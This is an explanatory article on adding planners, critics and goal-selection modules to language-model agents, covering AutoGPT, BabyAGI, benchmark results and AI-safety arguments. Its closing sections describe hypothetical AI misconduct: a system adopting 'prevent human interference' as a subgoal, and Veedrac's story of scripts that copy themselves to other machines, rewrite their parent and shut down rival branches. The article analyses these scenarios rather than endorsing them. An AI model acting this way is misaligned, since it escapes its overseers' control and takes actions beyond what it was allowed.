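# Adding planning and goal-selection modules to language models: capability gains and risks

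## Language models, agents, and the idea of joining them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. An agent is a system that chooses actions over more than one step, based on the outcomes it expects from them. In the first years of large language models, people mostly kept the two separate, with the model producing text and a person deciding what the text was for. Around 2022, engineers began to combine them by wrapping language models in software that supplies a goal, carries out actions and feeds back the results. Some also added parts that set intermediate goals, look ahead or score plans. AI safety researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much capability and how much danger such parts add.

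### Predicting text

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer, its place in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens x₁ to xₜ, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). In training, developers run the model over existing text and adjust the network's internal weights to reduce −log P for the token that followed. This value is close to zero when the model gave that token a high probability, and large when it gave it a very low one. After enough text, the network has learned grammar, facts and much about how arguments and computer programs are structured, because all of that helps it predict the next token.

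In a forward pass, a language model passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a 200-token reply takes about 200 passes. Each pass affects the next only through the text so far.

Suppose someone needs a new drain pump for a dishwasher and asks a language model on its own to get one. The model will probably explain how to find the dishwasher's model number on the door frame and suggest a few retailers. The advice may be good, but the model doesn't order the pump, and it has no way to detect whether every shop has sold out. The person still has to pursue the goal by trying the advice, judging whether it helped and coming back with another question.

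This is what people meant in 2023 when they described such models as answering without pursuing a goal. A reader commenting on the forum post *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems* called them "not directly goal-seeking at present" and thought that adding agency would be fairly easy. The reader also thought the description could stop being true if developers trained the models directly toward goals. The description was already a slight simplification, because developers had given the chat models of 2023 further training to follow instructions, using rewards based on people's ratings. But those ratings mostly concerned single replies, and seldom what happened in the world afterwards.

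### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. For example, a program might learn to buy products from an online shop by clicking. Its policy, usually written π(a | s), gives the probability of each available action a in each situation s. The designers assign a number, the reward, to each outcome, such as 1 if the program buys the right pump at an acceptable price and 0 otherwise. Training changes the policy so that clicks that came before a reward of 1 become more likely.

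Training is difficult because the reward comes late. An order might take fifteen clicks, of which only the last is rewarded, and it is hard to tell from a single 1 at the end whether the fourth click helped. Many systems therefore also train a critic, which learns to estimate V(s), the reward still to come from a given situation. If the critic gives 0.2 for the search page and 0.6 for the page of the right pump, then the click between them raised the estimate by 0.4, and the policy can learn from that click without waiting for the checkout. Ignoring the usual discount for delay, the training signal is r + V(s′) − V(s), where r is any reward just received and s′ is the new situation. A critic used this way is needed only during training. Also using it to choose actions, by comparing the situations the program could reach next, makes the system much more like an agent.

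Language models are trained on text about part numbers, checkouts and dishwashers, which a policy trained from scratch has to learn about by trial and error. This made it tempting to skip the trials and use a language model as the policy.

### The agent loop

That takes a scaffold, which some engineers call a "harness": the software around a model that supplies prompts, memory, tools and loops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same steps would work for ordering a pump.

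The software begins by writing a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of tools with a note on how to call each, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns text that is either a final answer or a tool call in an agreed format, such as a search for "drain pump" and the dishwasher's model number. The model cannot run the search itself, so the software runs it and appends the call and the results to the prompt. This completes one cycle of prompt, action and observation. The software then sends the longer prompt to the model. Since it now contains a request for a pump and a page of search results, the likely continuation is a call to open one of the results. The cycle repeats until the model returns text with no tool call in it.

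The network's weights don't change during the task, so the memory of the task is kept in the growing prompt. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, and Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is the main source for this form of the loop. It writes the policy as π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ is the whole record of observations and actions so far, and adds any piece of language to the set of actions. These added actions, called thoughts, change nothing in the outside world, but they go into the context and affect what the model produces later. In the pump example, a thought might be that the first result fits only the 2019 machine, so the next search should include the year.

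Yao and colleagues did this with a frozen model, Google's PaLM, and at most six worked examples in the prompt. The loop beat earlier systems by 10 percentage points on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and by 34 on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Those earlier systems had learned from thousands of tasks or more. Results were weaker on plain question answering. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, the loop got 27.4% right with access to Wikipedia, while the same model got 29.4% by reasoning step by step without looking anything up. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on building personal agents, still credits this loop with turning "passive text generators" into agents, and attributes its value to self-correction, since an unexpected observation feeds into the next thought. In 2022, however, the loop quite often failed to correct itself, and a characteristic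 failure was to keep repeating the same thought and action.

In the bare loop, the goal is a line of text near the top of the prompt. No separate part of the software tracks the remaining work or checks whether the last step succeeded.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two programs added planning and goal-selection modules to language models in the spring of 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, shared a "task-driven autonomous agent" on 28 March and then cut it down to a 140-line script called BabyAGI. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On AutoGPT*, Nakajima had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write the code. Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?* gives 30 March as the release date of AutoGPT, which was made by Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer.

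BabyAGI starts from an objective and a first task, both typed in by the user. The script sends the top task on its list to the language model along with the objective, and stores the result in a database that can be searched by meaning. It then prompts the model with the objective, the latest result and the remaining list to get new tasks, and prompts it again to put the list in order of priority. The script repeats this cycle with the new top task until someone stops it. In the pump example, the first task might be to find the part number. If the result is that the maker has discontinued that part, the model might add the task "find the successor part" and then move it to the top of the list. The same model plans the tasks and carries them out, and only the wording of the prompt determines which role it has in a given call.

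AutoGPT worked similarly but had more tools, including web search. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) defines an agent of this style as one that receives only high-level goals at the start, without step-by-step human guidance, and that produces a thought, reasoning, a plan and a criticism for each action. The criticism, the model's own text about whether the last step had gone well, served as the check. Significant Gravitas, Richards's company, advertised that the program would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". By mid-April, when Kahn (2023) reported on the excitement for Fortune in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, the idea had spread well beyond programmers. *Language model cognitive architecture*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the safety discussion took place, describes the language model in such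 systems as a "cognitive engine" and the other components as what makes the whole system goal-directed.

The programs performed worse than advertised. Yang and colleagues tested AutoGPT on WebShop, with requests such as one for a faux-leather folding storage box of a given size. Success meant buying the right product with the right options at the right price. With GPT-4, AutoGPT succeeded in 24% of 50 attempts. It bought something 68% of the time, and about a third of those purchases were correct. The comparison system, a small model trained to imitate human shoppers, succeeded 23% of the time. AutoGPT therefore roughly matched a specialist without any special training. It succeeded 12% of the time with GPT-3.5 and never with Vicuna, an open model that could not keep to the required format.

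*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) was a harder test. Its 466 questions are simple for people but tedious, such as finding the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on a government website. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need several tools and roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of tools and steps. One of the paper's authors worked at AutoGPT, so the test is unlikely to have been designed to make agents look bad.

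| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4, with a person choosing its plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

The 0.4% is a single question out of 245. Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT disappointing even at Level 1 compared with plain GPT-4, though it scored higher there in their own results. Weighting the levels by their number of questions, AutoGPT correctly answered about 4.7% of the whole set and GPT-4 alone about 4.2%, and only AutoGPT could use the web. On these numbers, the goal list and self-criticism added almost nothing, and AutoGPT took about forty times as long on Level 1. When a person picked the tools for each question (third row), the score roughly tripled, so GPT-4 could do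 more than AutoGPT got out of it. Mialon and colleagues suspect that AutoGPT's prompts and settings were at fault and call for a new evaluation.

Scores rose quickly after that. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a best result of 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public questions, achieved with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both the models and the software around them had changed by then, and the overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

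### The claim

Seth Herd, who had spent about two decades building computer models of how brains make decisions, published the claim at issue in September 2023, about six months after AutoGPT appeared. Herd calls the parts of a system that direct it toward outcomes its steering subsystems, and distinguishes three kinds. Herd wrote that adding them to AI that otherwise lacks agency, such as a language model, "may prove irresistible and dangerous, because it may allow rapid capability gains". Herd granted that language model agents had "yet to accomplish anything particularly impressive", but the argument was about what better versions would do. Herd also suggested that a separate steering subsystem might be easier to align with human intentions than the whole system around it. One part of the claim could be true without the others, since developers might find the additions irresistible but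 gain little from them, or gain a great deal from something else.

In 2023 all this was a forecast. The leading models of late 2026 work as agents, so we can now check it against events. The check is awkward because planning no longer happens in the same part of the system. BabyAGI's script kept the list of tasks and called for a new one after every step. Codex runs the plain loop and includes a planning tool that the model may call or ignore. Anyone who wants to credit or blame an added module for what agents can do now first has to identify which part of the system counts as that module.

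## What a steering subsystem is

A steering subsystem is the part of a brain or an AI system that directs it toward outcomes. Herd's three kinds differ in how the system chooses an action.

### Herd's three kinds of steering

The weakest kind of steering subsystem is a critic that developers use only in training, like the one that scored pages for the online-shopping program. The finished program acts out of habit, mapping the current page to a click without predicting anything. Herd compares this to a person who opens the fridge whenever they walk past it, hungry or not. More experience can refine the habit, so that a person who has just eaten walks on. Herd was inclined not to call this a steering subsystem, "just a method of creating a system that does ...", but granted that the distinction isn't sharp. Herd also saw no fixed limit to what such training might produce, and thought a system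 could learn to imitate a steering subsystem even if nobody had designed one into it.

A critic can also help to choose actions, which gives lookahead. For each available action a, a world model f predicts the situation that would follow, f(s, a). The critic scores each prediction, and the system takes the action with the best score:

a* = argmaxₐ V(f(s, a))

The shopping program would predict, before clicking, that one link leads to the right pump and another to a page of hoses, and it would follow the link to the pump. Predicting several moves in a row turns this into a tree search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. According to Herd, this is roughly where people begin to see "real" agency.

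In the strongest kind, the system chooses a specific goal, represents it explicitly, and plans from it, often backwards. For example, someone fixing a dishwasher needs a pump, needs a part number to order the pump, and has to read the label on the door frame to find the part number. Each of these becomes a subgoal. Herd thought that a system able to choose goals needs little extra to choose subgoals, because it can use the same mechanism for both.

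Goals in this sense differ from values. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd argued that what people call their values may be close to what a critic computes, which is an estimate of future reward that gives less weight to later rewards. A goal like replacing the pump by Friday is much narrower, and a person can drop it without changing their values.

Herd thought that, as of 2023, AI systems had lookahead and explicit goals only in very limited form. Herd counted language model agents among the systems with explicit goals because their software usually began by prompting the model for a plan to reach some goal, then handled each step separately.

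### The grounds in brain research

These distinctions come from Herd's earlier work on the brain. *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making* (Herd, Krueger and colleagues, 2019) models a decision as a loop with four parts. A Proposer, in the cortex, settles on one plausible plan. A Predictor, also mostly in the cortex, may then predict the plan's outcome. An Actor, in the basal ganglia deeper in the brain, accepts or rejects the plan, and a rejection sends the process back to the Proposer. Afterwards, a Critic compares the actual outcome with what the brain expected and signals the difference with a burst or dip of dopamine, which trains the Proposer and the Actor. This difference plays the same role as r + V(s′) − V(s) in reinforcement learning.

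Herd and colleagues simulated the loop on an abstract task. The model received one of ten situations and one of four goals, and had to find which of five plans would reach the goal. The full model got faster with experience because the Proposer's first suggestion was more often good enough. A version without the Predictor was quick and could handle simple tasks, but did poorly on the full one. Another version, which drew its candidate plans at random instead of learning to propose them, was slower but did better on combinations absent from its training because it could not form habits. A fourth version predicted only how good the result would be, not the result itself, and Herd and colleagues say this makes the distinction between habit and prediction less clear.

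This is much of the basis for Herd's view that agency comes in degrees. The simulation shows that one circuit can cover the range from habit to deliberation, but it is weaker evidence that human brains work this way.

For that, Herd relied on recordings from animals and, openly, on introspection. Herd and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys chose between two options while researchers recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. The neurons mostly represented the value of one option at a time and alternated between the two. Herd later argued that dopamine seems to signal the estimated value of whichever option an animal is considering, so that the same critic trains habits and helps make choices. Strictly, it signals the change from the previous estimate, which is useful for comparing options one after another. On this view, people probably search a tree of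 limited depth and use these estimates to decide which branches to drop. Herd acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly tested this for long and complex decisions.

Kuperwajs (2026) reviews research on how people plan many steps ahead in chess and 4-in-a-row, where they have to ration their thinking. The need to ration applies beyond games. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) explains that a system with an internal model of its surroundings can plan a path from wherever it is to any goal, but may need too much computation at the moment of decision. A habit takes much less computation but is harder to redirect.

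### Three other uses of the word

In *Steering systems*, the forum writer Max H uses a similar term for something larger. A steering system is a whole running system that chooses, from a set of actions, those that lead toward specified outcomes. Max H was mainly worried about systems that do this better than a smart human. The chess engine Stockfish is a steering system within a chess game, and it steers much better at level 9 than at level 1. A single reply from a language model probably isn't a steering system, at least for anything beyond producing text. Max H attributed most of the agency in language model agents to a "relatively tiny bit of glue code" that joins the model calls together. Herd's term refers to a part inside such a system, so a system can steer in Max H's sense without having an identifiable steering subsystem.

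AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses almost the same words as Herd for nearly the opposite part of the brain. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, more than 90% of the brain by volume, produces useless outputs at first and learns within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which evolution has largely hard-wired. It supplies innate drives and sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem. In Byrnes's simplified example, a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms end up with very different skills.

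Byrnes separates these drives from goals such as getting out of debt, which also depend on learned concepts. An essay in Asterisk explains that the Learning Subsystem models the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. Most of what Herd calls steering therefore happens in Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. Byrnes even puts the amygdala there, while Herd places it in the dopamine critic. The essay cites some evidence for the two-part theory, including a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, but it calls the theory "far from validated in its details". In AI, the closest equivalent of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem is the reward function that developers write for training. Adding such a subsystem to a language model would mean giving it new rewards, whereas Herd meant adding a planner.

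Activation steering, which is unrelated to steering subsystems, edits a network's internal activity while it runs. Engineers find a direction v associated with some feature of the text, such as spatial description, and add a multiple of it at one layer, changing that layer's activity from h to h + αv. The output then contains more of that feature, or turns to gibberish if α is too large. The edit adds no prediction, goal or choice between actions.

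### A test for agents

Herd borrowed a definition of agency from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). An agent, in this sense, is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe, but it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

The mouse in an example from Kenton and colleagues is a steering subsystem. It stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. If the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, the two probabilities swap,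 and a mouse that has learned about the ice should head left.

The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants. Suppose the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. The mouse then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice still affects whether it gets cheese, it will respond to changes in where the cheese is likely to be.

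The definition distinguishes lookahead from a critic used only in training. Say the online shop swaps the effects of two buttons, so that the left one now saves an item for later and the right one puts it in the basket. A program whose policy was frozen after it learned the old arrangement will keep clicking on the left until someone retrains it. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a frozen policy from reinforcement learning is generally not an agent, but that the policy and its training process together are one. They treat a thermostat the same way, because it won't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

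A program with lookahead can adapt without retraining. Once its world model includes the swap, it gives the predicted result of a left click a low score and clicks on the right instead. Herd went a little further and said that lookahead ensures that a system meets the definition. That is true only if the world model can be updated to reflect the change. With an outdated model of the shop, the program would search carefully and still click the wrong button.

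The test doesn't distinguish lookahead from explicit goals, because both kinds of system adapt when the effects of their actions change. Telling them apart requires changing the goal. If the owner gives up on the repair and wants a used dishwasher, a program whose critic learned to value only pages about pumps will keep looking for pumps. A program that represents its goal explicitly can replace the goal and plan again.

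Language models make the test harder to apply. Kenton and colleagues note that humans are easy cases, partly because an experimenter can tell them what has changed. An experimenter can also tell a language model in an agent loop. Although its weights are frozen, the model will probably click the right button if the prompt includes the fact that the shop has swapped its buttons. It can pass the test without a separate world model or critic, so a pass is evidence that the system is an agent but doesn't show that it has a steering subsystem.

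The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the diagram. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues analyse a simple learning system in which an actor takes the action that a critic rates highest, while training fits the critic's ratings to the actual reward. Their method finds two agents if the diagram shows the actor and critic separately, and one if it shows only the action, its result and the reward. Both descriptions are accurate. But a diagram that treats the actor as a passive mechanism leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. A reader of the paper's forum version objected that agency is more of a gradient than a yes-or-no property, which fits Herd's view better than a single test does.

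### Where the steering part sits

Herd's account suggests that a part of a system counts as a steering subsystem if it assigns values to predicted states, searches ahead, or chooses goals and breaks them into subgoals. A critic that developers use only in training doesn't count. This rule is workable, but some cases are hard to settle.

A chess engine such as Stockfish is the clearest example of a steering subsystem. Its search code generates moves, works out the resulting positions from the rules, and passes them to an evaluator. The search and the evaluator are the steering part, and without the search only a function that scores positions would be left. Max H asks whether the engine could still win if someone banned certain openings. If the ban is included in the search's rules, the search will look for another route. But although the engine can look ahead, its goal is fixed, so it cannot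 choose to aim for a draw against a child.

Whether telling a language model to "make a plan" gives the system a steering part depends on what happens to the plan. If a person reads the plan and acts on it, that person does the steering. If software stores the plan and gives the model each step as a task, as BabyAGI did, the prompt and the surrounding loop together form a steering part of the explicit-goal kind. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on a framework for AI agents, similarly describes AutoGPT as breaking a high-level goal into subtasks, carrying them out and revising the plan. The model could already break down the goal, as Herd acknowledged, but the software makes the plan determine what the model works on next. No part of this arrangement has to predict whether the plan will work.

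Sampling many answers and keeping the best one is a borderline case. The software samples n answers from the model, an evaluator scores each, and the user sees only the top one. The evaluator selects from outside the model, but whether it steers depends on what the scores measure. Suppose the answers are emails to a parts supplier and the evaluator picks the most polite. If the supplier starts to ignore polite emails, the choice stays the same, as with the rock. Now suppose the answers are computer programs and the evaluator runs each one to see whether it does the job. If the machine changes so that a different program works, the evaluator picks that program instead. This is close to one-step lookahead, except that the evaluator tests each program rather than predicting its result.

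A scaffold that adds only memory adds no steering part. Memory affects the model only through the prompt, since a model can use only the text it receives in a given call. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) builds a formal model of scaffolds on this fact. In its example, an agent's commitment to privacy is active only if the relevant text is in the context and can affect the next output. Likewise, if the software shortens a long history and leaves out the price limit for the pump, the limit stops guiding the purchase. Memory can therefore keep a goal active, but something else has to choose it. BabyAGI's task list served as memory and was also part of a steering subsystem, because the script used it to choose the next task.

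The hardest case is a language model that developers have trained, with reinforcement learning, to plan in its own text before answering. Such a reasoning model may list options, guess where each would lead and pick one. Developers may have used a critic during training, but they added no separate planner to the finished system. Any steering comes from the network's weights and the text it writes for itself. This is the possibility Herd allowed for, that training alone might produce something like a steering subsystem. It is difficult to check from outside. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that no established method reliably attributes goals to such systems, though it reports decoding multi-step plans from a model's internal activity. Developers also can't remove this planning by deleting a component, as they could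 with BabyAGI's task list.

### Memory and tools without steering

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes a scaffold as connecting the model to the outside world and structuring its reasoning and planning. Only the second function can involve a steering subsystem, but the first can greatly increase capability. A calculator lets a model multiply two seven-digit numbers reliably. A search engine gives it the current price of a dishwasher pump, and a stored note with the dishwasher's model number saves it from looking for the label again. None of these additions sets goals, predicts results or compares plans.

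They can still turn a model into part of an agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) holds that the repeating loop distinguishes an agent from a single prompt, and counts self-driving cars and chess engines as having such loops too. In a bare loop with a search tool, the model picks each action itself, and the whole system may well steer toward the user's goal in Max H's sense. But it has no added steering subsystem in Herd's sense, because the software only runs the tool and returns the result.

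This complicates any comparison between a plain model and an "agent", because readers can't tell from the label what the agent adds to the model. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes researchers using the word both for a language model with web search, code execution and laboratory automation, and for a pipeline of models with elaborate prompts. If the first does better than the model alone, the gain might come entirely from web search. Similarly, GPT-4's score on GAIA roughly tripled when a person chose its plugins, but this added both tools and human judgment, so readers can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

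A fair test of steering would give two systems the same model, tools, memory and number of calls to the model, and switch off only the planner or the evaluator in one of them. The number of calls matters because a system that samples twenty answers has twenty chances to be right. The result also depends on which tools the systems share. A planner that can't look anything up can't find out that a shop has sold out of pumps, so it may appear useless in a test without a web browser and valuable in a test with one.

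## The argument that adding one would be tempting and dangerous

In 2023 the case for expecting much from an added planner rested more on reasoning than on controlled tests. Herd set out part of it in *Steering subsystems*, the post that contains the claim, and Max H and other forum writers had already supplied much of the rest. Nobody stated the whole argument in one place, but it comes down to five premises:

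1. Language models lack a steering subsystem.
2. Building one costs little compared with training the model.
3. Adding one to a capable model brings large and fast gains.
4. Developers will therefore add one.
5. The combined system carries risks that its parts did not carry separately.

### Who supports which premise

Herd states that brains have steering subsystems and language models don't. Max H compares the hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars behind GPT-4 with a script that one developer can write. Herd also thought that getting AI systems to choose goals would take no breakthrough, and withheld some ideas about how the brain does it, partly because they might advance capabilities. In the forum thread *How would a language model become goal directed*, the person who had asked the question wrote in 2026 that the answer now seemed "blindingly obvious".

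Herd and Max H both expected large gains, Herd because abilities support one another in the brain and Max H because developers can replace one part of such a system with a better one. Both also expected people to build these systems. Max H thought a single researcher experimenting in a lab might be enough, though whether developers would hold back depends on their incentives as well as the cost. Max H argued most fully that the combination is dangerous even if the parts are safe. Herd's main example of the danger, given only briefly, is that a system that breaks its task into subgoals might adopt "prevent human interference" as one of them.

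Herd hedged the claim with "may" and called the evidence that breaking problems into parts helps language models weak. Herd also noted that Tree of Thoughts, a method that searches over a model's partial answers, had worked on toy problems designed to break into parts, but still thought that an explicit mechanism for doing so "can only help". That was too strong, since AutoGPT later scored below plain GPT-4 on the Level 2 questions of the GAIA benchmark.

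Herd also gave language model agents "a round no-idea 50% chance" of being the first route to self-improving, thoroughly agentic artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is a guess about which technology gets there first, not about how likely the added parts are to work or to cause harm. If another technology came first, Herd still expected it to have lookahead and explicit goals because both are so useful.

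### Why Herd expected the parts to help one another

Psychologists use "executive function" to cover the various ways the brain directs its own processing, such as keeping a goal in mind, checking a result or stopping to think. With a plain chatbot, the user does these things. Herd expected scripts to do them instead by sending the model extra prompts, such as asking whether the last step had reached its subgoal or whether the recent history looked repetitive. AutoGPT often got sidetracked, and Herd compared it to people with damage to the brain areas that support executive function.

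Episodic memory is the recall of particular past events. AutoGPT had a rough version of it. Like BabyAGI, it kept a searchable store of earlier results, and it pasted matching passages into the prompt. Herd thought this would both preserve information and reduce distraction for the model, because the prompt would contain only the relevant passages.

Executive prompts and memory retrieval should also improve each other. In one of Herd's examples, an agent fails to order a hairbrush. The software uses an executive prompt to ask the model which part of the task went wrong, and the answer determines which memories it retrieves. If the checkout failed, it can retrieve memories of orders from similar websites. If the search found no hairbrush, it can retrieve cases where a shop used another name for one.

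An example with invented numbers illustrates why this might matter on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single failure ruins it, and the model gets each step right with probability p = 0.9. The model completes the task 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time. Adding a checker that catches a share c of the failures and allows one retry raises the success probability of each step to p + (1 − p)cp. With c = 0.5, the completion rate rises to 32%. A memory that raises p to 0.95 would give 36% without the checker and 59% with it. If the memory also helps the checker catch 80% of failures, which is the kind of interaction Herd had in mind, the rate reaches 79%.

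Training could have the same effect, though. A model trained to p = 0.99 would complete 82% of the tasks with no checker or memory. Herd acknowledged that continued development of large models might surpass the whole approach, and that frequent calls to the best models are slow and expensive. Herd later guessed that the obvious improvements to memory and executive function would lead to AGI with perhaps ten times as many model calls as plain prompting.

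Proponents of the argument expected progress to be fast, partly because many people could contribute. Only a few companies can train a leading model, but individuals and small businesses can write and share scripts, and a better memory module makes everyone's executive prompts more useful. The scripts would also draw on abilities the models already had. AI safety researchers call this an overhang, meaning capability that existing models could show quickly after a small further investment.

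### Max H's design

In *Steering systems*, Max H sketches a system that searches through possible future states of the world, as a chess engine searches through positions. The sketch borrows from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game, and from Dreamer, which does something similar in Minecraft. It has four components:

- The action set, A, contains everything the system can do from its current state. Max H suggests the functions of Playwright, software that controls a web browser.
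- The world modeler, W, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the actions available there. If the system has really performed the action, W can use the observed result to correct its prediction.
- The evaluation function, E, takes a state and returns a score. It might be a network trained on examples that people have scored, a formula, or a person who rates descriptions of states.
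- The pruning heuristic, P, takes a state, the evaluation function and the available actions, and returns the few actions worth exploring. It also decides whether to perform each one or only predict its result.

About fifteen lines of pseudocode join them. The code scores the current state with E and stops if the score passes a target. Otherwise it gets a short list of actions from P, uses W to predict where each leads, and repeats the procedure from each predicted state.

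Pruning makes the search feasible. With 50 possible actions on each web page, a full search six steps deep would consider 50⁶ final states, or about 15.6 billion. Max H imagines a human pruner who instead lists ten plans at the start and, at each later step, keeps only the action that continues each plan, which leaves 60 states to examine.

Performing actions during the search keeps W's predictions from drifting too far from reality, but it also makes the search riskier than a chess engine's. A chess engine can abandon a line of play without consequence, whereas if this system orders a pump on three branches of its search, the owner receives three pumps. Max H therefore wants P to perform actions only where the consequences are minor and don't interfere with other branches.

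### A search by hand

Suppose the system has to get a dishwasher working by Friday. It can buy the first pump in the search results, look up the part number on the maker's website, or ask the maker's support desk. E estimates the percent chance that the dishwasher will work by Friday. For now, P allows every action, and the system follows the plan with the best score.

If the system looks one step ahead, buying scores 30, looking up the number 20 and asking 10, so it buys. Looking two steps ahead, W and E might give these scores:

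| First action | Then buy | Then look up | Then ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| Look up | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The best plan is now to look up the number and then buy, although looking up scored lower than buying at the first step.

Next, someone installs a stronger world modeler. It predicts that the maker has discontinued the part, so searching for the old number will find only leftover stock that ships slowly, and that the support desk will name the successor part within minutes. The score for looking up and then buying falls from 70 to 40, and the score for asking and then buying rises from 50 to 90, so the system switches to asking. If the new predictions are right, the upgrade raised the actual chance of success from 40% to 90% without any change to the other three components.

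How much the stronger world modeler helps depends on P. Suppose P always drops the option of asking the support desk because support desks are usually slow. The new world modeler lowers the old plan's score to 40, but that plan is still the best one left, so the system chooses it anyway, though with a more accurate estimate.

Max H lists other changes that could have sudden effects, including a better pruning heuristic, more time to run, and a bad evaluation function that someone installs by accident or out of curiosity. If E counted the pumps delivered by Friday, for example, the same search would lead the system to buy twice. Max H concludes that such a system could abruptly become dangerous even if researchers had proved each part safe in isolation and no part had developed hidden goals or a tendency to deceive.

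The design still had supporters two years later. In *jdp reviews IABIED*, jdp expected AGI to combine a language-model-like policy with a planner that searches over cycles of thought and action, or "MuZero but with LLMs basically".

### The paperclip script

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the forum writer Veedrac starts from a model that seems to lack everything dangerous. It only predicts text, has no wants, keeps no memory between calls, and gets the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought per call. But its intuition is better than that of any person who has ever lived.

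A user asks a language model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. The model returns a short script that prompts a language model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The user reads the script and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The code might have crashed. (As published, the script misspells the variable that holds each idea, so the second prompt would not include the idea.) It might have sent thousands of emails or placed a dozen orders. In the worst case, one call returns a suggestion that the separate programs coordinate. Later calls produce code to track the remaining time, rewrite the parent script and start copies on other machines. One branch starts storing its results in a database,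 works much better than the others, and shuts them down. All of the improvement takes place in the programs around the language model, which doesn't change.

In Veedrac's explanation, the model proposed an agent because an agent was a good answer to the question, not because the model wanted to become one. "Optimality", the tiger of the title, is how good the answers are, and very good answers to hard questions will include dangerous ones. The agent can be a set of clumsy scripts, because "all the agent piece has to do is pump the optimality machine". If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest calling another model.

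Veedrac's story is a good argument that withholding a steering subsystem is a weak safeguard if the model can write one on request. It is less convincing about what happens next, because it assumes a model so capable that a crude loop can start it improving itself. About a year later, BabyAGI used much the same loop, and people ran it willingly. The results were closer to the crash in the story than to the takeover, which suggests that the loop does little without a very strong model. The user in the story could also have read the script and refused to run it, and Veedrac agrees that refusing is easier when no agent is already running.

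### Whether the combination creates the risk

Veedrac was responding to *Practically a Book Review*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander discusses a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, and Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI. Ngo proposed an AI that produces plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that anyone could turn it into a dangerous planner without changing its internals, by describing the real world to it as the hypothetical situation. Nate Soares, who moderated, expected some listeners to object that this system only describes plans, while the dangerous kind carries them out. Yudkowsky granted the difference but called the planner "only one line of outer shell command away from being a Big Scary Thing".

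This supports the premise that steering is easy to add, but it fits poorly with the premise that the combination creates the risk. Yudkowsky thought the danger was already in "the structure of planning", and the extra line of code only allowed it to take effect. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly traces the problem to the difficulty of searching for powerful plans that don't kill everyone, whether an AI carries them out or only writes them down. Max H, by contrast, allows that every part might be safe by itself. Yudkowsky's view implies that safety tests should concentrate on the planner, but even a perfect test of the planner would miss something if Max H is right.

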